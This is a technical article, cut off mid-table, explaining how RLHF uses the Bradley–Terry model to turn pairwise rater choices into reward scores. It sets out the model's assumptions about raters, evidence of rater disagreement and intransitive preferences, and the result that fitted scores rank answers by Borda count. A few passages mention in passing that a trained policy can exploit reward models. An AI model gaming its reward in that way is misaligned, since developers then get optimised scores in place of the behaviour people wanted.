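# The Bradley–Terry model in RLHF and what it assumes about human raters

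## What does RLHF assume about the people who rate answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on raters' judgements of which of two answers is better. The raters are people, or models standing in for them. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or helpfulness, because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Training needs numbers, so developers usually convert the raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model in the 1920s for scoring tournaments, and statisticians have since used it to rank sports teams, chess players and wines. When used in RLHF, the model assumes that every rater perceives the same hidden value in an answer and reports it with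 some random error.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. They give this model a prompt and sample two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates how far the two can differ, using a question about how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence of advice about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room, while the other is a formatted plan with headings and numbered steps. A rater reads both and picks one.

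According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, showed them between four and nine answers to each prompt, and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the data covered 33,000 prompts. Most of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to infer what the customers wanted.

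The developers then fit a reward model to the choices. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The choices are the only evidence in the data of what people want from the system, which is called the latent human objective.

In the last step the policy (the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No rater takes part. Without a brake, this step would push the policy towards text unlike anything the raters compared, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, r for the score, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. Training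 maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the best policy under this objective:

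π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the starting model's answers, and the difference between two answers' scores sets the factor by which their relative odds change.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater picks answer y₁ over answer y₂ as

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

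where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, as with Elo ratings in chess.

To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable. Write y⁺ for the answer that a rater chose and y⁻ for the one the rater turned down. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a maximum into a minimum. The result is the training loss:

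L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This is the negative log-likelihood of the data. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with a force of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score. The force is 0.05 if the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 95%, and 0.95 if it gave that choice a probability of 5%.

Sports leagues and model leaderboards have far more data per competitor than RLHF has per answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a reward model's training set, each answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a win rate, so the reward model has to rely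 on comparisons of similar answers to similar prompts, many of which other raters made. Pooling comparisons this way makes RLHF affordable, but it also treats raters as interchangeable.

### A rater with random errors

One derivation of the logistic curve assumes that each answer has a true utility, that a rater perceives this utility plus a random error drawn independently for each answer, and that the rater picks whichever answer looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

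A Gumbel error can be written as −log E, where E is an exponential waiting time with rate 1. The rater picks y₁ when u₁ − log E₁ is larger than u₂ − log E₂, or equivalently when E₁ · exp(−u₁) is smaller than E₂ · exp(−u₂). These two quantities are also exponential waiting times, with rates exp(u₁) and exp(u₂). If two independent events have rates a and b, the first occurs before the second with probability a / (a + b). So the rater picks y₁ with probability exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)).

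The Boltzmann choice rule also gives the Bradley–Terry model. It says that an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(u / T), where u is the option's utility. With two options, the probability of picking the first is the logistic function of (u₁ − u₂) / T. The temperature T sets the scale of the noise, so choices are close to coin flips when T is high and nearly always favor the better answer when T is low.

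Thurstone's 1927 model instead assumes normally distributed errors, so it uses the cumulative normal curve rather than the logistic one. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

### What a 75% win rate can mean

Suppose raters prefer the formatted sleep plan to the single sentence in 75 of 100 comparisons. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency, so σ(gap) = 0.75. The odds are then three to one, so the score gap is ln 3, about 1.10.

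Two different groups of raters could have produced that figure. In the first, every rater chooses the plan three times in four. In the second, three-quarters of the raters always choose the plan and the rest always choose the sentence. Asking each rater the same question four times would distinguish the groups, because a rater in the first would give four identical answers about 32% of the time, while a rater in the second would always do so. But the usual data has one choice per pair. Even with repeated questions, the loss wouldn't distinguish the groups, because it doesn't include who made each choice.

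The Bradley–Terry model generally represents raters who waver, not a crowd divided by fixed preferences. It can represent a divided crowd on a single pair of answers, because Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from raters who never waver. Each of their raters has a fixed personal bias for or against every answer, and these biases follow a Gumbel distribution across raters. But the derivation assumes that each rater's biases on different answers are independent, so someone who preferred the short answer about sleep is no more likely than anyone else to prefer the short answer about tax. A rater who generally likes brevity would tend to prefer both, and no set of scores can represent that pattern. When a crowd divides along such lines, the gap of 1.10 reflects only how many raters are on each side, not how strongly they prefer their answer.

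Policy training can amplify the effect of a score gap. By the formula for the best policy, a gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds between the two answers by 3 to the power 1/β. The odds on the plan triple when β = 1 but rise by a factor of 59,049 when β = 0.1, so the quarter of the crowd that wanted one sentence will then hardly ever get it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn in general terms that seemingly minor errors in the scores can grow during this step. They also report that many prominent deployments reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the model, in which case a 75% split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote.

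### Five assumptions about raters

Sun and colleagues observe that the early RLHF papers never spelled out what the formula requires of the people behind the data. Written as claims that evidence could contradict, the requirements are these:

1. All raters share one utility. For each prompt and answer there is a single true value, the same whoever is judging, and disagreement is noise around it.
2. A rater's choice depends only on what the reward model receives, which is the prompt and the answers. Anything else that affects the choice is hidden context.
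3. Errors are random and not systematic. No kind of answer gains, on average, from raters' mistakes.
4. One noise scale holds for all questions. A utility gap that produces a 75% win rate on an easy question produces 75% on a hard one.
5. Choices are independent. The error in one choice carries no information about the error in another.

OpenAI's description of InstructGPT casts doubt on some of these assumptions. The company told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions, and the reward model does not receive the instructions as input. On independence, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that comparisons within one ranking task are "very correlated". When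 the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team then processed all the comparisons from each prompt together, which improved accuracy on held-out data, but the rater model still did not account for the correlation.

The assumptions also constrain how separate comparisons relate to one another, so they can be tested. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the utility gaps add up to 2 ln 3, and A must beat C 90% of the time. If no set of scores can match the raters' choices, the model is misspecified. Differences in noise can also distort the scores. If raters are twice as noisy on a hard question, a utility gap that gives 75% elsewhere gives 63%, and a reward model with a single noise scale treats the extra noise as a smaller difference in quality.

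If all five claims hold, and the reward model is flexible enough and has enough data, it recovers the shared utility, measured in units of the noise, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant can't be determined because adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions that differ only by such constants lead to the same best policy, so the unknown constant does no harm in policy training. However, a score of 4 on one prompt can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 2 on another.

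Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, since any score that rises with the true utility picks out the same best answer. They therefore propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. The argument works for choosing the best of several finished answers. It is less convincing for training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the size of the difference between two answers' scores then affects how likely the trained model is to give each one.

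### Direct preference optimization

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no reinforcement learning. It would be natural to think that the assumptions about raters disappear too, but they do not. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the score in terms of the policy:

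r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. Call the remaining term s(x, y). Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

L = −Σ log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the score, and all five assumptions still apply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of such methods, likewise describes DPO as eliminating the reward model but keeping the step that turns pairwise choices into single scores.

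### The allowance for random answers

RLHF already used the Bradley–Terry loss before it was applied to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the loss to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Raters compared pairs of video clips, with each clip lasting one to two seconds, and typically took three to five seconds to respond. They could also call two clips equally good, which the researchers counted as half a choice for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

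However, the researchers adjusted the plain Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, the chance of a mistaken choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate even on obvious cases. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. Predicted probabilities then range from 5% to 95%, and a 75% win rate implies a gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25, compared with 1.10 under the plain formula. With this adjustment, a single choice that contradicts the scores can add at most about 3 to the loss, while under the plain formula the added loss keeps growing with the gap.

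The loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* omits this precaution, as does the standard loss in Lambert's textbook. In this respect, the version of RLHF that spread to chatbots assumes more reliable raters than the 2017 original did.

### Where Bradley–Terry reward models remain in use

In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert still calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind. The evidence in laboratories' technical reports from late 2025 and 2026 is more mixed.

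A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so human raters have little to add. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for such tasks. RLHF is left with questions that are harder to check, and even for these, several laboratories have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that reason in words about an answer before grading it. NVIDIA adopted one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing research in which such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so give the policy less to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this type compares every pair of answers that the policy samples for a prompt. By *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA was comparing each answer with a fixed one from another model, Gemma 4, and averaging the grades over a set of written criteria, or rubrics. DeepSeek went furthest by dropping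 reward models that output only a score and making the policy its own judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human labels.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives the clearest sign that trained reward models are still in use. Its developers combine rules, generative judges and trained "outcome reward models". They value the outcome reward models because their scores are steady and take little compute, but concede that a policy can exploit them more easily. The report's description of these models does not specify the loss, so they may or may not be Bradley–Terry models. According to Lambert, the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, also used reward models for general preferences, alongside automatically checked rewards. It is likewise unclear whether those were Bradley–Terry models.

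Model size may partly explain why the reward models in textbooks differ from those used in laboratories. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares reward models that output only a score with generative ones. The score-only models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from scaling to 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A team with a modest budget therefore has good reason to stay with Bradley–Terry, more so than a frontier laboratory. There is little direct evidence that the largest developers still train Bradley–Terry models in 2026.

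A generative judge still relies on the assumptions about raters. NVIDIA trained the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* partly on human preference data, including votes from a public chatbot leaderboard. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, built on the same kind of data, receives the conversation and two answers and returns one verdict, regardless of who the original raters were. This approach may drop the logistic formula, but it still assumes that raters share a single standard and that the conversation and answers contain everything relevant to a choice.

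### The central question

If the five assumptions hold, the learned score is an estimate of the latent human objective, rough when data is scarce and better with more comparisons. If they fail, more data brings the score closer to some other quantity, which depends on who the raters were, what they could not see and which answers they compared. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, for example, raters who disagree produce scores that rank answers by Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer from the comparison set. This distinction also affects how to describe the trained system. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function. A value learner in such a game would use human behaviour as evidence about a still-unknown objective.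 The policy in RLHF maximises a score that the reward model has already fixed, and whether that still counts as pursuing what people want depends on what the score measures.

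## How well does the model describe real raters?

If raters share one utility and differ only by random error, as the model assumes, the win rates from their comparisons should fit a single ranking, and a rater's characteristics should not predict which side they take in a disagreement. The evidence against these predictions is more direct for AI raters than for people, because researchers can ask an AI rater the same question as many times as they like.

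### Disagreement between raters

Most preference data has one label per pair of answers, which hides disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In the first, MultiPref, four raters judged each of the 10,000 pairs. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of both answers in 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. They called a pair diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

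By that definition, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The usual public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so it understates how much the raters disagreed.

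Raters agree more when they have a written criterion for each comparison. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several media, reports a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement between raters) of 0.70. But its raters were a small group of PhD students, and its developers discarded 23% of samples because the criteria were vague or too specific and another 15% because raters could not agree.

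### Do raters agree with themselves?

The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as probabilistic, so disagreement alone does not contradict it. A small repeat test suggests that raters' choices do vary. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The model predicts this pattern, since a larger utility gap should produce steadier choices.

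If a rater sees the same pair twice and picks one answer with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. Four independent raters with that much noise would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs, a higher rate than in MultiPref. The repeat test has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it can't establish whether noise explains the disagreement, but it shows that frequent disagreement is weak evidence that raters have different preferences.

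Inconsistent choices are a bigger problem if they lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from the wording or order of the options. Raters can also be consistent but judge by different standards, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The researchers removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. If those raters' errors had cancelled out, average ratings would have barely changed, but they shifted by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

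That is evidence against the third assumption, that errors are random, although the inconsistent raters may also have held different views from the rest. The data are ratings, not choices between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many RLHF comparisons, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably do reflect stable preferences.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify the causes of disagreement. They developed ten categories from a random sample of 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories consistently, and reached moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

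| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
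| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Most of these causes are things reasonable people disagree about. Factual errors and other defects, which a hasty rater might miss, contributed to only 14% and 24% of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste drives most disagreement, contrary to the assumption that raters share one utility.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method is indirect. A label such as "length" means that the answers differ in a way that could split opinion. It doesn't indicate whether a rater who chose the shorter answer would choose it again, which is needed to distinguish a preference from a mistake.

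Raters may also find both answers good. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics, with three answers per prompt and three raters for each. Raters marked each answer as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority approval. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

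The headline figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it may seem. Raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study does show that raters can approve of the answer that loses a forced choice. The Bradley–Terry model can give two equally good answers equal scores, but a single forced choice per pair doesn't record whether the rater liked both.

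### A test for a single ranking

Win rates can test the model without anyone guessing at raters' reasons. Suppose the question about sleeping better has a third answer, a plain paragraph. Raters prefer the formatted plan to the paragraph 70% of the time, and the paragraph to the single sentence 60% of the time. The plan then has a higher score than the paragraph, which has a higher score than the sentence. The gap between the plan and the sentence is larger than either of the other two gaps, so the plan must beat the sentence at least 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it must do so about 78% of the time.

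The general rule is called strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two

The rule holds for any model in which a rater compares two true utilities, each with an independent error from the same distribution. This includes Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve. If the plan beats the sentence only 65% of the time, no set of scores fits, even if another such curve replaces the logistic one.

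A divided crowd can break the rule even if no rater ever wavers. Consider three groups:

- The first wants detail and ranks the plan above the paragraph and the paragraph above the sentence.
- The second dislikes headings and ranks the paragraph first, then the sentence, then the plan.
- The third dislikes dense text and ranks the sentence first, then the plan, then the paragraph.

If 60% of raters belong to the first group and 20% to each of the other two, the plan beats the paragraph 80% of the time and the paragraph beats the sentence 80% of the time. Given those two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the plan beats the sentence 94% of the time, but the plan wins only 60% of the time.

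With three equal groups, the majority preferences form a cycle. Two-thirds of raters prefer the plan to the paragraph, two-thirds prefer the paragraph to the sentence, and two-thirds prefer the sentence to the plan. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, to show what the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, although raters split two to one each time. More data does not correct this. Some researchers respond to cycles by training the policy on win rates instead of scores, an approach called Nash learning.

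### Chatbot Arena votes

Real votes also break the rule, but the best-known examples compare whole language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined seven sets of human votes, five of them from Chatbot Arena. All seven violated strong stochastic transitivity, and four contained cycles. In votes on image tasks, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even so, every dataset had one model that beat all the others.

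Some of these violations may be sampling error. The researchers worked from raw win rates, and in one cycle among image generators the winning margins were 52%, 52% and 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split at 95% confidence takes nearly 10,000 comparisons of the same pair.

Even if the cycles are real, the result is hard to apply to reward models, because a model's win rate is an average over many prompts. If the three equal groups in the earlier example were types of prompt instead of groups of raters, the models would still form a cycle, even if everyone agreed on the best answer to every prompt. The Arena violations therefore cast doubt on leaderboards that rank models by a single score, but they are poor evidence about how raters judge two answers to one prompt.

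### AI raters

AI raters form cycles among individual answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two now-outdated models to compare answers to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers were circular on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it was judging. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had circular preferences on 21% to 23%. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, no cycles remained between the models being judged, so averaging can hide cycles as well as create them.

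A few cycles could come from noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that explanation on seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine, an online experiment), which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, showed each pair in both orders and used random labels for the options.

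Their null hypothesis was that a model has one ranking and adds noise. They computed each item's Borda count against the other 49 items and fitted a curve that converts the difference between two Borda counts into a win probability. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell and passed through 50% at zero, so the test did not rely on the logistic formula. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with as many comparisons as the real one, and measured the average amount by which win rates in each dataset fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires.

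The real shortfall was larger than noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. It remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time. The typical excess over the simulations was 1 to 9 percentage points, though it was almost zero for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

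Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several internally consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, share of the choices and rate of random answers. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. When they applied it to human votes from the Moral Machine, one ranking that favored children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of comparisons, and another that favored doctors and executives accounted for 26%.

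On factual questions, the extra rankings reflected persistent mistakes about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in its main one. Such errors are neither random nor independent, so they conflict with the third and fifth assumptions even when everyone agrees that there is one true order.

The evidence against a single ranking with independent noise is stronger than the evidence for several rankings. The mixture found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, but the same choices still failed the test. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns. The null hypothesis is also an approximation, since differences in Borda count closely match differences in score only when the scores are close together. Comparing jokes or isotopes is also different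 from judging long chatbot answers, as AI raters do in RLHF.

### The case for needing only the order

RLHF has produced useful chatbots despite all this, perhaps because training does not need an accurate rater model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on the Bradley–Terry model, give a precise form to their argument that the right order is enough. Write r for the true utility and r̂ for the learned score. For any two prompt-and-answer pairs, their order-consistency condition is

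(r̂₁ − r̂₂) · (r₁ − r₂) > 0

The difference in learned score between two answers must have the same sign as the difference in their true utility, so the learned score is a strictly increasing function of true utility. Raters need only pick the better answer with a probability that rises from 50% towards 100% as the utility difference grows, whatever the shape of the curve. The Bradley–Terry loss is then one convenient way to find the order of the answers, and a developer can use it without assuming that the logistic formula describes people.

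To show that other methods work, Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on single answers. Every comparison provides two training examples, a winner and a loser. The classifier is given one answer at a time and estimates how likely it is to win. The logarithm of the estimated odds is the answer's score. If the classifier labels both answers in a pair correctly, it also orders them correctly, so its errors on single answers limit how many pairs it can misorder.

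They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they sampled 500 answers and measured the quality of the one the reward model scored highest. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

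The raters in these experiments were simulated. An existing reward model supplied the true utility, and the researchers added logistic noise to its choices, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore described these raters correctly by design, yet a method that didn't use it did better. This is good evidence that the formula is unnecessary when raters share one utility, but the experiments did not include raters with different preferences.

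The accompanying theorem also covers fewer cases than the argument, because it applies only if the learned model matches more than 85% of raters' noisy choices. If raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, as the repeat test suggests, even a perfect reward model would match only 80% of their choices. If there is one true order, enough data can still reveal it from much noisier choices, but this theorem does not guarantee that.

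Xiao and colleagues offer a second defence, based on how developers collect data. They assume that every pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one vote. Then, if one answer wins all its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it the highest score, and if the votes form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it. However, the "majority" for each pair is then a single person. If a crowd prefers the plan to the sentence by three to one, there is a one in four chance that the only vote goes to the sentence, and the fit will reproduce that result.

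### What the order leaves out

The best-of-500 test doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, but policy training with a drift penalty depends on those gaps. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. The reward model ranks the answers correctly, but with β = 1, training on the true utilities would multiply the odds of the best answer over the second by 2.7, while training on the learned scores would multiply them by about 8,100.

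If each pair gets one vote and the votes form a consistent ranking, they don't determine the size of the gaps between scores. Once the scores follow that ranking, scaling them all up by the same factor always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

Tests on real labels suggest that score gaps are a poor guide to how strongly raters agree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each of their two datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. The models were about as confident on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of only the majority vote. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average win probability of 79% on pairs with high agreement, and 66% on pairs that most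 raters had called a tie. A 66% probability corresponds to a score gap of about 0.66, and with β = 0.1 policy training would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by roughly 760.

The defence is weaker when there is no single true order, because the order-consistency condition is defined in terms of r, which then doesn't exist. In the crowd split 60/20/20, if raters compare all three pairs equally often, both the Bradley–Terry loss and the classifier will rank the plan first, the paragraph second and the sentence last. That order is correct only for the first group, and a better loss function can't make one ranking correct for all three groups.

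## What does the reward model learn when its input leaves out something that moved the rater?

Training a reward model produces a single ranking of responses even when no single ranking suits every rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies which ranking it produces. The paper treats differences in taste, changes of instructions and plain error as hidden context, which affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

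### Hidden context

To define it formally, write u(a, z) for the utility of answer a when the hidden context takes the value z. The rater picks whichever answer has the higher utility under that value, so the outcome of a comparison is

O(a, b, z) = 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise

The dataset records the choice but not z. Over many comparisons it therefore reflects only an average:

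p(a, b) = average of O(a, b, z) over the distribution of z

This is the rate at which raters prefer a to b. The formula needs no separate term for random error, because z can include a rater's lapse in attention.

Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context:

- Raters differ from one another. Here z is the rater's identity, which developers discard when they pool everyone's comparisons.
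- Developers mix labelling objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, contains some comparisons of which answer is more helpful and others of which is less harmful.
- The rater knows something that the reward model does not, such as the date.
- Judgement is noisy. In this case z is a list of random errors, one for each answer, and independent normal errors give Thurstone's model.

Context stays hidden only if the reward model cannot infer it from the prompt. In HH-RLHF, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke a harmful answer, so reward models trained on both halves learned to infer from the prompt which objective applied. To study an objective that the prompt did not reveal, Siththaranjan and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective.

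### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the answers to a prompt by Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating an answer drawn from the set. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

1. For a pair a and c, the loss is −p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(c, a) log σ(r(c) − r(a)). Its derivative with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one.

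2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero for every answer. Summing over all the other answers c gives

   Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

   An answer's predicted win rates must have the same total as its observed win rates, though each individual prediction may be wrong.

3. Count each answer as tying with itself, which adds ½ to both sides, and divide by n. The right-hand side is now the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is f(r(a)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all n answers. The function f is the same for every answer.

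4. Each term in f rises with t, so f does too. A higher score therefore always goes with a higher Borda count, and the two rankings are identical.

If one answer wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum unless developers add a penalty for large scores. The penalty adds another term that rises with the score, so the argument still holds.

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who described the voting rule in the 18th century. With n candidates, each ballot gives n − 1 points to the candidate in first place, n − 2 to the next and none to the last. A candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so the total measures how often voters rank that candidate above the others.

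Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. Under that assumption, the scores recover the true strengths and the link to voting causes no problem. Lowell Anderson and colleagues came closest to the present form of the theorem in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

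A similar result holds for DPO, which skips the reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough data, the factor by which DPO multiplies an answer's probability follows the order of the Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting makes the scores rank answers by how many rivals each one beats, which is Copeland's rule.

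### Three answers, three groups of raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a small example to show how far Borda count can depart from expected utility, the average of an answer's utility over the hidden context. Their hidden context divides raters into three groups, which assign these utilities to answers A, B and C:

| Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
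| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

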